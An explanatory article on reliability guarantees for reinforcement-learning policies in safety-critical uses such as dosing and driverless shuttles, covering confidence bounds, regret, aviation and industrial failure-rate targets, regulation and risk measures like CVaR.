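# Reliability guarantees for reinforcement learning in safety-critical deployment

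## What a reliability guarantee for a learned policy says

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act over a series of steps. At each step, the program observes the state of its surroundings (such as a patient's blood pressure and heart rate, or the positions and speeds of nearby cars), chooses an action, and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions. Today it is often a neural network, which training adjusts so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. An episode is one complete run of the task, such as a hospital stay or a trip. The return is the total reward in an episode, and many methods discount it by giving later rewards less weight.

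The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of the possible states, the possible actions, the rewards, and the transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state for every state and action. The model assumes that these chances depend only on the present state and action. A drug's effect can depend on another drug the patient took an hour ago as well as on current blood pressure, so the designer has to include the earlier dose in the state for this assumption to hold. The learning program usually doesn't know the transition probabilities and has to learn from experience.

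In online learning, the program gains experience by acting, in the real world or in a simulator. In offline learning, it learns from a fixed set of records without trying anything out, so the risk begins when the policy is deployed. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) point out in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that offline learning is itself safe because the program never interacts with the real environment during training.

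People who know the task can help in several ways. Demonstrations are records of an expert doing the task, from which the program can derive a policy or a starting point for one. Advice is a suggested action or information that the expert offers during learning, on request or unprompted. In an intervention, the expert takes over the controls. Constraints are limits the expert sets beforehand, such as a maximum dose, and a shield can enforce some of them by blocking actions that are too risky according to a model. A fallback policy is a trusted policy that the system can revert to. The adviser need not be especially skilled, and García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count a simple controller as a possible teacher.

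### The five parts

Training raises the return, and a policy with a high return can still fail now and then, perhaps badly. Whoever approves the policy needs a separate statement about failures. For a driverless shuttle it might read as follows:

> With 95% confidence, the shuttle collides on at most one in 10,000 trips on its fixed city route in daylight and dry weather, provided that the test trips were a random sample of the trips it will make and that nobody changes the software.

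This sentence has the five parts that any such guarantee needs:

- The property is a collision during a trip. Near misses and red lights fall outside it.
- The bound is one trip in 10,000. Where such a number should come from is a matter for whoever sets the target.
- The confidence is 95%. If the true collision rate were above the bound, evidence this favourable would turn up at most 5% of the time.
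- The assumptions are random sampling and unchanged software.
- The conditions of use are the route, the light and the weather. At night the sentence gives no information at all.

The bound and the confidence are easy to confuse because both are probabilities. If the two numbers were swapped, the shuttle's operator would be 99.99% confident that at most 5% of trips end in a collision, which allows 500 collisions in 10,000 trips. A claim that a policy is "99.99% safe" could refer to either the bound or the confidence.

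Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, sample runs of a trained policy and fit functions that identify the states from which it behaves safely. Their method gives lower and upper bounds on the probability of breaking a safety constraint, at a confidence level the user chooses. The guarantee holds only if the runs sampled in training represent those that will occur in deployment. Prashant and Easwaran call this assumption trivial, although their introduction lists differences between training and deployment among the obstacles to safety. The assumption is not trivial in a hospital. If the policy moved to a ward with older patients, the bounds would no longer be guaranteed, however high the confidence level.

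### On average, with high probability, on every run, in the limit

The most common constraint in the research literature requires the expected total cost per episode to stay below a threshold, using a cost that the designer defines for unsafe behaviour. An average can hide very bad outcomes. García and Fernández reproduce an example from Matthias Heger in which two policies have expected returns of 311 + 2γ and 310 + 2γ, where γ is the discount factor. Ordinary training would choose the first policy, even though its worst possible return is 44 + 2γ and the second policy's return never falls below 310 + 2γ. Risk-averse objectives, such as conditional value at risk, which averages over a chosen worst fraction of cases, exist to correct this preference.

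A high-probability guarantee limits how often an episode goes wrong at all. The shuttle sentence is of this type. Wachi and colleagues call the corresponding training constraint a joint chance constraint, because it covers all the steps of an episode jointly, and they describe it as quite hard to solve directly. Most of the work they survey therefore falls back on approximations or extra assumptions. One such approximation replaces the constraint with a stricter condition on an average, by way of a simple inequality:

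$$P(\text{at least one unsafe step}) \le E[\text{number of unsafe steps}]$$

If the expected number of unsafe steps per episode is at most 0.0001, then on average at most one episode in 10,000 contains an unsafe step. This limit is overcautious, since one failure that lasts 50 steps counts 50 times. A limit on an average cost is useful here only if the cost counts unsafe steps and the threshold is tiny. A looser threshold, or a graded cost such as discomfort, gives a much weaker guarantee.

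Guarantees that cover every possible run are stricter still. Formally, they hold with probability 1, which means that the set of runs violating them has probability zero under the model. Wachi and colleagues note that policies meeting such constraints usually earn less reward. These guarantees also suit some properties far better than others. A dosing program can keep the dose below a maximum on every run because it controls the dose. It probably cannot do the same for the patient's blood pressure, because any realistic model gives rare reactions some positive probability.

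Much of the classical theory gives guarantees in the limit of infinite data. For example, Q-learning, an early algorithm, keeps a running estimate of the expected return from each action in each state. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, proved that these estimates converge with probability 1 to the values of the best policy, for MDPs with finitely many states and actions, and checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies every logical step. Such checking is useful because peer review can miss serious errors. Zhang recounts that a major result in one peer-reviewed convergence paper turned out to be entirely wrong. However, the theorem does not give a number of steps after which the estimates are good enough, and every real policy is deployed after finitely many steps. The "best" policy is also the one with the highest expected return, so the algorithm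 could converge to Heger's first policy.

### Safety in training and safety after release

García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as learning in problems where safety matters "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Which of these phases a guarantee must cover depends on where and when the policy learns. If all training takes place in a simulator, a crash during training harms no one, so only the finished policy needs a guarantee. If the policy learns on real patients or real roads, or continues to learn after release, every intermediate version needs one too.

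Wachi and colleagues tabulate which algorithms have proofs of safety during training and which have proofs of safety after training has converged. Methods with constraints on each step typically have both. Several of the best-known algorithms, including constrained policy optimization (CPO), which is available in a number of public software libraries, have neither in the table.

Newer work aims to keep the system safe throughout learning. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) draw a finite set of plausible models of the system's behavior and require the policy to satisfy the constraints in all of them. They prove that, under regularity conditions, the system stays safe during learning with high probability.

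Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove a result that comes close in form to the shuttle sentence, and it is worth following the arithmetic. Their constraint can require that the system remain in a safe set for a whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ. A second probability covers the luck of training. If the first policy is safe, then with probability at least 1 − Kδ̄ no policy in a series of K updates breaks the constraint by more than a margin, which consists of the bias in the estimates and a sampling error that shrinks as each update draws on more episodes. For 95% confidence over 1,000 updates, δ̄ has to be 0.00005. The number of episodes N needed for each update must then satisfy, among other things,

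$$N \ge \frac{2B^2 \ln(4/\bar{\delta})}{\epsilon^2}$$

where B bounds the estimate from any single episode and ε is the sampling error that the user will tolerate. For a target of one failure in 10,000 episodes, ε can hardly be larger than 0.0001. With B equal to 1, the formula gives about 2.3 billion episodes per update. A further condition grows with the number of parameters in the policy.

Mestres and colleagues trained policies in simulation for a humanoid robot and a small drone, then ran them on the real machines. In simulation, the policies broke the safety limits much less often than those from a standard algorithm. But the researchers acknowledge that the experiments did not meet the condition on N. They also used a smoother cumulative cost because the yes-or-no constraint tended to stall learning. They describe the proven bounds as loose compared with the safety achieved in practice,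 which is encouraging about the method. But the case for these particular policies rests on the observed runs, with the theorem as motivation.

### Formal and empirical guarantees

A formal guarantee is proved from a model of the task. The proof is certain within the model, but the model may not match the hospital ward or road where the policy will run. An empirical guarantee is inferred from observed runs. It needs no model of how the system works, but it does need enough runs, and they must resemble future ones. Guarantees often combine the two approaches, as in the work of Prashant and Easwaran, which uses a theorem to derive a bound from sampled runs.

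Driverless taxis provide a large empirical example, though the evidence concerns whole vehicles, regardless of how their software was trained. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found that Waymo's robotaxis had a crash rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas and years. The property was involvement in a crash that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and the researchers had to judge this from written descriptions of each incident. The conditions of use were public roads other than freeways, in four cities, from 2021 to 2024.

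Those conditions matter more than the headline figure suggests. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. There were 64 crashes in total, in about 50 million driverless miles. A city considering the service could not assume that the headline 68% reduction would apply there. Waymo publishes its own crash rates, overall and by city, with 95% confidence intervals, which give the measure of confidence that a percentage alone lacks. It shows only cities with enough miles for a statistical comparison.

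### Why low regret does not imply safety

Many theorems about reinforcement learning bound a quantity called regret, and a reader in search of assurance will meet it often. Regret is the reward lost against the best policy, summed over episodes. If the best policy has expected return ρ* and the program follows policy π_k in episode k, with expected return ρ(π_k), the regret after T episodes is

$$R(T) = \sum_{k=1}^{T} \left(\rho^* - \rho(\pi_k)\right)$$

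Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that the best policy always earns 1. A total regret of 100 over 10,000 episodes is then an average loss of 1%. That total could come from a loss of 0.01 in every episode, or from 9,900 perfect episodes and 100 complete failures. The failure rate in the second case is a hundred times the rate that the shuttle sentence allows.

The figure of 100 is also realistic. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) notes that in most problems of interest, worst-case expected regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, and the square root of 10,000 is 100. At that rate, ignoring constants, it would take 100 million episodes for the permitted failures to average one in 10,000. The permitted total also grows without limit, so an algorithm with optimal regret may make infinitely many mistakes. The paper gives the example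 of drug treatment, where a regret bound cannot distinguish rare severe complications from frequent minor side effects.

Another family of theorems, probably approximately correct (PAC) bounds, counts bad episodes instead. They guarantee, with a stated confidence, that at most a stated number of episodes fall short of the best return by more than a tolerance ε. This is closer to what people need for a safety decision, but an algorithm can satisfy the bound and still fall short by ε/2 in every episode. Dann and colleagues strengthened the definition to cover all tolerances at once and built an algorithm that meets it. Their bound still permits a very large number of bad episodes: for a small problem with 100 states, 5 actions and 10 steps per episode, and a tolerance of 0.1 out of a possible return of 10, the formula gives 50 billion, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

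Regret also inherits any flaws in the reward. If the reward gives a large bonus for speed and a small penalty for a collision, the best policy may collide, and a program that copies it perfectly has zero regret. One remedy is to measure regret on the safety constraint itself, but the usual sum lets good episodes offset bad ones. Suppose the limit is 10 expected minutes of dangerously low blood pressure per hospital stay, and a program alternates between policies with 15 minutes and 5 minutes. Its constraint regret is zero after every second stay, even though half of the patients were treated under a policy that breaks the limit. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, call this error cancellation and observed it in simple simulations. Their alternative, strong regret, counts only the excess over the limit, which in the hospital example comes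 to 25,000 minutes over 10,000 stays. They also give an algorithm whose strong regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average excess shrinks towards zero. Each term is still an expectation, so a policy with an expected 5 minutes per stay adds nothing to strong regret, even if those 5 minutes come from one patient in a hundred who spends more than eight hours with dangerously low blood pressure.

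## Setting the failure rate the system must meet

Safety engineers derive limits such as the shuttle's one collision in 10,000 trips from the harm a system can do, since the mathematics of learning cannot determine them. They list the hazards, assess the severity of each, set a tolerable rate of occurrence for each level of severity, and divide that rate among the components that could cause the hazard. They treat a learned policy as one of these components.

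### From hazards to rates

The best-known limits on failure rates come from civil aviation. Regulators of large aeroplanes call a failure catastrophic if it would kill many people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, and they allow each catastrophic failure condition an average probability of at most about 10<sup>-9</sup> per flight hour. The limit is about 10<sup>-7</sup> for each hazardous failure condition, which could kill or seriously injure a few people, and about 10<sup>-5</sup> for each major one, which significantly reduces safety margins or adds to the crew's workload.

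The figure of 10<sup>-9</sup> goes back to a rough calculation. Accident records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They then assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that an aeroplane has about 100 potential catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share:

$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9} \text{ per flight hour}$$

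Industrial plants use IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, and standards derived from it. IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a limit on the failure rate. The limit depends on whether a safety function acts only on rare demands, like an emergency shutdown, or runs continuously.

| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour, continuous use |
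|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10<sup>-2</sup> to 10<sup>-1</sup> | 10<sup>-6</sup> to 10<sup>-5</sup> |
| SIL 2 | 10<sup>-3</sup> to 10<sup>-2</sup> | 10<sup>-7</sup> to 10<sup>-6</sup> |
| SIL 3 | 10<sup>-4</sup> to 10<sup>-3</sup> | 10<sup>-8</sup> to 10<sup>-7</sup> |
| SIL 4 | 10<sup>-5</sup> to 10<sup>-4</sup> | 10<sup>-9</sup> to 10<sup>-8</sup> |

Suppose a chemical reactor's pressure controller loses control about once in ten years, and the operator tolerates one rupture in 20,000 years. The emergency shutdown may then fail on at most one demand in 2,000, which puts it in SIL 3.

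These rates apply most directly to hardware, which wears out at random. A software error is present from release and causes a failure whenever particular inputs trigger it. Developers therefore aren't expected to measure a failure rate for software alone, either in aviation practice or under IEC 61508. Instead, the severity of the hazard determines how rigorously they must specify, review and test the code. Aviation has five grades of rigour, called development assurance levels (DALs), from A for catastrophic failures to E for failures with no effect on safety.

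This substitution works poorly for a neural network, because no reviewer can trace one of its weights to a written requirement. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on their upcoming standard for machine learning in aviation, describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". A measured failure rate therefore becomes central evidence again for a learned component.

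### The illustrative requirement

Our illustrative requirement has the same form as the shuttle's. The developer must show with 95% confidence that the probability of a serious failure is at most 10<sup>-4</sup> per episode. The following example uses invented numbers to show how a hospital could arrive at this requirement.

A policy sets the infusion rate of a drug that raises blood pressure, and an episode is one patient's stay in intensive care. The safety team lists the hazards: too little drug, which starves the organs of blood; too much, which can cause a stroke; a frozen sensor, which can mislead the policy; and a faulty pump, which can deliver the wrong dose. Each of these could kill or permanently injure a patient, and the hospital tolerates one such harm from the whole system in 50,000 stays, or 2 × 10<sup>-5</sup> per stay. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices,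 gives no such figure and leaves manufacturers to set their own criteria.

The team gives half of this budget to the pump, the sensors and the staff who set them up, and the other half, 10<sup>-5</sup>, to the policy. It then defines a serious failure of the policy as a stay in which the policy's doses hold blood pressure outside stated limits for more than 15 minutes. Nurses will correct most of these episodes in time, and the team estimates that one in ten ends in lasting harm. The policy's allowance is therefore

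$$P(\text{serious failure}) \le \frac{10^{-5}}{0.1} = 10^{-4} \text{ per stay}$$

The 0.1 is the least certain number here. If nurses come to trust the machine and check it less, half of the serious failures might end in lasting harm, and the allowance would shrink to 2 × 10<sup>-5</sup>. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". Technical safeguards also call for caution. If a shield stopped nine unsafe doses in ten, the policy alone could fail ten times as often and stay within the allowance, but only if the two failed independently, and a frozen sensor would probably cause both to fail.

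The illustrative requirement of 10<sup>-4</sup> failures per episode is modest by the standards of aviation and even of today's driverless taxis. If a stay involves 50 hours of dosing, the requirement equals 2 × 10<sup>-6</sup> per hour, which lies in the SIL 1 band and is 2,000 times looser than aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure. For a 20-minute shuttle trip, it equals 3 × 10<sup>-4</sup> per hour, which is too loose for any SIL. A service with 1,000 trips a day could have a collision every ten days. The robotaxis in the insurance institute's study had one crash in roughly 156,000 trips, assuming five miles a trip. Proving that a system meets the requirement is still demanding, since it takes about 30,000 test episodes without a failure. A direct test of 10<sup>-9</sup> would take some 3 billion flight hours.

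### What aviation authorities ask of machine learning

EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. It covers AI that assists people or works with them under their oversight. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers supervised learning (from labelled examples) and unsupervised learning (from unlabelled examples). Reinforcement learning is to follow later. The proposal is not yet in force. Public comments closed in March 2026, and Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had yet to respond to them by September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular fields of aviation.

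EASA's draft concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 (EASA, 2026), includes reinforcement learning and explores automation with a remote human supervisor or none. The agency took comments on the draft until 12 August. A concept paper has no legal force, but EASA said in the previous issue, from 2024, that it may refer to the material in the conditions for an individual certification project. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the new draft, reports that EASA accepts that no one can check every behaviour of a learning system. The agency would have developers declare the conditions in which the system may operate and show that it performs well within them. Critics doubt that developers can meet all of the agency's objectives. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) cites work which found that developers can verify some objectives only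 by experiment and others not at all.

The industry standard, ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, is narrower. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft due for publication on 31 December 2026, six months later than the committee planned in 2025. As SAE International and EUROCAE described the draft, the first issue allows only supervised learning that ends before deployment. Developers must first do the usual hazard assessment, and may not use the standard if the assessment gives a level above DAL C, the level for major failures, which are limited to 10<sup>-5</sup> per flight hour. A neural network whose failure could bring down an airliner is therefore out of scope, however its developers trained it.

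Once frozen, a policy trained by reinforcement learning is just another neural network, so the reason for excluding it probably lies in the evidence needed to assure it. Assurance for supervised learning rests largely on showing that the training data are correct, complete and representative of the conditions of use. In reinforcement learning the policy generates its own data by acting, usually in a simulator, so assessors would have to examine the simulator and the reward as well. The committee has left the subject to a second issue, and EUROCAE aims to publish an analysis of the gaps by 30 June 2027.

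### Vehicles, plants and hospitals

For road vehicles, two published documents matter most, and both are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers cases where a vehicle causes harm although nothing has broken, for example because a camera misreads a shadow. Most errors of a learned policy are of this kind. Under the standard, manufacturers set acceptance criteria, derive validation targets from them and monitor vehicles in the field. It applies largely regardless of how a function was developed, and has no separate rules for reinforcement learning. ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, adds guidance for AI in vehicles. It isn't confined to supervised learning, though its detailed treatment of data sets suits that method best, and it calls for manufacturers to reassess a model when they change it. Neither document prescribes a failure rate. EU rules of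 2022 for fully automated vehicles give an indicative rate of 10<sup>-7</sup> deaths per hour of operation, based on accident data for existing cars, trucks and buses. The illustrative requirement for the 20-minute shuttle trip would be consistent with this rate only if at most one collision in 3,000 were fatal.

In industrial control, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mentions AI only as a way to correct faults, and advises against it from SIL 2 upwards. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), technical report TR 5469, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The report is informative and sets no requirements, so nobody can claim compliance with it. Its successor, the TS 22440 series, will contain requirements. BSI, the British standards body, says the series covers all types of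 AI, with specific details on machine learning, so reinforcement learning is included. The series is unfinished. Comments on the committee draft of the part with worked examples closed in April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project record.

Using a conventional safety function as a guard is the most practical of these arrangements for a plant today, because the safety claim rests on equipment that engineers know how to assess. The policy's failure rate still matters. In the reactor example, suppose that a learned policy replaced the pressure controller and lost control once a year instead of once in ten years. The emergency shutdown would then have to fail on no more than one demand in 20,000, which is SIL 4, a level that plant designers try hard to avoid.

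For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has issued two non-binding guidance documents, one final and one still a draft. The final one, from August 2025, concerns changes after release. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that a manufacturer can submit a plan of future changes along with the device, and then doesn't need a new application for each change the plan covers. A policy may thus be updated, but only within limits the agency has reviewed. The draft, from January 2025, covers the whole life of an AI-enabled device. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, it recommends that a submission include, among other things, a description of the device, validation of its performance and a risk management plan. *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (Chen, 2026) still treated it as a draft in May 2026, and the FDA has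 it on the lower-priority list of guidance to finalise. Both documents concern AI-enabled software in general, which includes reinforcement learning. The agency weighs a device's benefits against its risks and sets no general failure rate, so a manufacturer would have to justify 10<sup>-4</sup> for its own device.

The EU's AI Act applies across these sectors. Its requirements for high-risk systems, which apply regardless of training method, include risk management, data governance, record-keeping, human oversight, and appropriate accuracy and robustness. The Act permits systems that keep learning after release if their developers guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs distort later inputs. Developers must test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance, but they choose the thresholds themselves.

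Most of these duties do not apply yet. An amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* records, and postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone high-risk systems. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, includes critical infrastructure here, so this date could matter for a policy that controls a power or water supply.
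- **2 August 2028** for AI embedded in products under EU safety legislation, such as medical devices. A dosing policy would normally belong here, and the existing law on medical devices applies to it in the meantime.

For cars and aircraft, regulators instead write the Act's requirements into the rules for each sector, as in EASA's proposal. Under the amendment, the Act no longer applies directly to machinery either. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that this leaves workers' protection uncertain, since the European Commission has until August 2028 to put equivalent safeguards into the machinery rules. They imagine a forklift whose AI-controlled emergency brake fails to recognise a worker, and which keeps no record that could show why.

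### Which yardstick to use

Because the rules contain so few numbers, whoever approves a policy has to choose a standard. A fixed rate needs the simplest evidence, which is an upper bound on the policy's own failure rate, at the agreed confidence, in the conditions of use. It can be set without knowing how well people do the same job, but it may then be too strict or too lenient. Suppose clinicians cause a serious failure in one stay in 1,000. A policy that fails in one stay in 5,000 would miss the illustrative requirement, and a hospital that rejected it would keep a practice five times as dangerous. If clinicians fail in only one stay in 50,000, a policy could meet the requirement and still fail five times as often as they do.

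Requiring the policy to be "no worse than the human expert" avoids both mistakes, but it also requires measuring the human failure rate, which is often poorly known. If a hospital's records show 3 serious failures in 30,000 stays, the estimate is 10<sup>-4</sup>, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 × 10<sup>-5</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>-4</sup>. A cautious assessor would hold the policy to the lower figure. The patients also have to be comparable, since a policy that treats only the easier cases will look better than the doctors who treat the rest. Even when the patients are comparable, a policy can match the experts' average by beating them on routine cases while failing on some that any expert would handle, so the evidence should cover important subgroups separately.

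An examination is an easier way to compare a policy with people. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes a policy that recommends turns and changes of altitude to keep aircraft apart. Its developers trained it in a simulation of London's airspace that draws on over 20 million flights, and it completed a qualification adapted from NATS, the main British air traffic control provider. Examination results are good evidence about people because long experience connects them with later performance at work. No such experience exists for learned policies, and a few dozen simulated exercises cannot reliably reveal a failure that occurs once in 10,000 episodes.

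In practice the two yardsticks overlap. Regulators started from accident records when they set aviation's 10<sup>-9</sup> and the EU's 10<sup>-7</sup> deaths per hour, so each fixed number is also a comparison with past performance. EASA expects its AI proposal to maintain the current level of safety. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA's concept paper could also let a system that makes operations safer overall qualify for an assurance level one step lower, though never where a failure would be catastrophic. Reducing scrutiny this way seems sensible where the developer has good evidence of the benefit, but such evidence is scarce for a new RL policy.

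British safety law adds a third standard, which requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). An operator must adopt a further safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Meeting a target failure rate is therefore not enough. The operator also needs a list of the measures it considered, with estimates of each measure's cost and how much risk it would remove.

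If the dosing policy met the illustrative requirement exactly and treated 10,000 patients a year, it would cause one serious failure a year and, on the earlier estimate, one lasting injury in ten years. A backup controller that halved the failures would prevent half an injury over that decade. If the hospital valued the prevention of one injury at £1 million, the benefit would be £500,000. The hospital would have to install the controller if it cost £400,000, and probably even if it cost £800,000, because that cost would exceed the benefit but not grossly.

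ALARP alone could permit a dangerous system if every improvement were very expensive. The Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, therefore combines it with fixed limits. It regards an annual risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, as intolerable in almost all circumstances. A hospital or shuttle operator could likewise treat the illustrative requirement as a limit that applies regardless of cost. It could lower that limit where experts already do better, and apply the ALARP test to the remaining risk.

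## Choosing a risk-averse objective

Once a developer has a limit such as one serious failure in 10,000 episodes, they must decide what training should optimise. The average return can hide rare disasters, so developers of safety-critical policies usually cap a cost or give bad outcomes extra weight. Neither approach specifies a failure rate, so whoever approves the policy has to work out what rate, if any, the objective implies.

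### A limit on expected cost

A constrained MDP adds a cost for each step to the ordinary model, and a limit d on the expected total. Training looks for the policy π that solves

$$\max_\pi \; E\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d$$

Most algorithms replace the limit with a penalty on cost. They maximise reward minus λ times cost, raising λ while the average cost exceeds d and lowering it when the average cost is below d.

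*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) uses a small maze to show the weakness of limiting only the average cost. A short path to the goal costs 2, or 20 if a guard is standing on it, which happens in 15% of episodes. A long path always costs 4 and earns less reward. With a limit of 5, the short path is acceptable because its average cost is 0.85 × 2 + 0.15 × 20 = 4.7. The ordinary constrained algorithm chose it in all ten training runs, although it costs four times the limit whenever the guard is there.

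In *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026) object that an expected total spreads the danger of one moment over the whole episode. A car, for example, has to keep its distance at every time step, because a collision can happen in any one of them.

### Four measures of risk

Risk measures replace the average with a number that depends more on bad outcomes. Let X be the total cost of an episode, and let a be the fraction of worst episodes that matters, such as 0.05. Petrik's summer-school lecture *Safe RL* (2023) gives the standard formulas for rewards. For costs they become the following.

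Value at risk (VaR) is the cost that at most a fraction a of episodes exceed:

$$\text{VaR}_a(X) = \min\{t : P(X > t) \le a\}$$

It takes no account of how bad the episodes beyond that point are. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages over them:

$$\text{CVaR}_a(X) = \min_t \left\{ t + \frac{1}{a} E\big[(X-t)_+\big] \right\}$$

Here (X − t)<sub>+</sub> is the excess of the cost over t, or zero if there is none. The entropic risk measure weights each cost exponentially, with a parameter β > 0 for the strength of the aversion:

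$$\text{ERM}_\beta(X) = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln E\big[e^{\beta X}\big]$$

Entropic value at risk (EVaR) removes the need to choose β by taking the most favourable value for a given worst fraction:

$$\text{EVaR}_a(X) = \inf_{\beta > 0} \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \frac{E\big[e^{\beta X}\big]}{a}$$

For the same a, VaR is never larger than CVaR, and CVaR is never larger than EVaR. Some authors use this parameter for the worst fraction of outcomes and others for the remainder, so "CVaR at 0.95" and "CVaR at 0.05" can be the same quantity.

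Suppose policy A has a cost of 100 with probability 0.01, policy B has a cost of 1,000 with probability 0.001, and both otherwise have zero cost.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Mean cost | 1 | 1 |
| VaR, worst 5% | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 20 | 20 |
| CVaR, worst 0.1% | 100 | 1,000 |
| Entropic measure, β = 0.01 | 1.7 | 314 |
| EVaR, worst 5% | 77 | 534 |

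The worst 5% of A's episodes consist of 1% with a cost of 100 and 4% with no cost, so their average cost is 20. For B the average is 0.001 × 1,000 / 0.05, which is also 20. CVaR at this level is therefore the same for both policies, even though A fails once in 100 episodes and B once in 1,000.

The measures that distinguish the two policies all rank A above B, even though A fails ten times as often. That ranking is reasonable if a cost of 1,000 really represents ten times the harm. But under the illustrative requirement, every serious failure counts equally, and B's failure rate is ten times the limit while A's is a hundred times the limit. A developer who switched from CVaR to EVaR to be "more risk-averse" could end up further from meeting the requirement.

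Petrik also warns against the popular shortcut of defining CVaR as the average cost of all episodes that cost at least the VaR. This is wrong when costs take only a few values. Policy A's VaR is 0 and every episode costs at least 0, so the shortcut averages all episodes and gives 1 instead of 20.

### From CVaR to a failure probability

CVaR limits the failure probability p if the developer knows the minimum cost of a failure. Suppose costs are never negative, every serious failure costs at least C, and CVaR over the worst fraction a of outcomes equals c, where c is less than C.

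If p were a or more, the worst fraction a would contain nothing but episodes costing C or more, and their average could not be below C. So p is less than a. Now take any group of episodes that makes up a fraction a of the total and includes all the failures. Its average cost is at least pC/a, and CVaR is the highest average that any such group can have. Hence c ≥ pC/a, or

$$P(\text{serious failure}) \le \frac{a\,c}{C}$$

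For policy A this gives 0.05 × 20 / 100 = 0.01, and for policy B it gives 0.001. Both values are exactly right, and they differ only because of C.

To meet the illustrative requirement using CVaR over the worst 1% of episodes, c can be at most 1% of C. Using the worst 5%, it can be at most 0.2%. These limits are much tighter than developers normally set, and routine costs use them up quickly. Suppose that every normal episode costs 1 and that a failure, with probability 0.0001, costs 1,000. CVaR over the worst 1% is then about 11, which gives a bound of 1.1 × 10<sup>-4</sup>, just over the requirement. The same kind of argument applied to the mean cost, about 1.1, gives a bound of 1.1 × 10<sup>-3</sup>. The CVaR bound is ten times tighter because it leaves out the routine cost of the other 99% of episodes.

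If the cost is 1 for a serious failure and 0 otherwise, CVaR has no such advantage. It equals p/a whenever p is below a, so capping it at c is the same as capping the average cost at ac. For a yes-or-no failure, a constrained MDP with a limit of 0.0001 expresses the requirement directly. A graded cost is useful in practice because the learning program can learn from near misses, whereas the yes-or-no constraint tended to stall learning in the robot experiments of Mestres and colleagues. A sensible compromise is to train on a graded cost and judge the finished policy on the yes-or-no one.

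### Bad luck and bad estimates

In this literature, "risk-averse" can mean averse to bad outcomes that occur by chance even when the model of the task is perfect, or averse to errors in a model learned from limited data. Petrik gives the example of a farm that sprays against pests. The weather is random, whereas the pests' response to a pesticide is fixed but unknown to the farmer. More data would reveal how the pests respond but would not make the weather less variable.

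The difference between a known risk and a risk from doubtful data matters when many people depend on the same policy. Suppose one dosing policy is known to harm one patient in 100. Another has a 1% chance of having been trained on misleading records, in which case it harms everyone; otherwise it harms no one. The next patient faces a 1% risk under either policy. Over 10,000 patients, however, the first policy harms about 100 people, while the second has a 99% chance of harming no one and a 1% chance of harming all 10,000. Monitoring would expose the faulty records after a few patients, but it would not reduce the first policy's known 1% risk.

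To guard against chance, a developer applies CVaR or another risk measure to the outcomes of episodes. To guard against estimation error, the developer applies the measure across the average outcomes under plausible models, or optimises for the worst model in a set, such as a set of possible transition probabilities. A method may address only one of these risks. For example, Expert-Supervised RL, which learns from clinical records, treats the significance level of its statistical tests as the degree of risk aversion, so it is averse only to estimation error.

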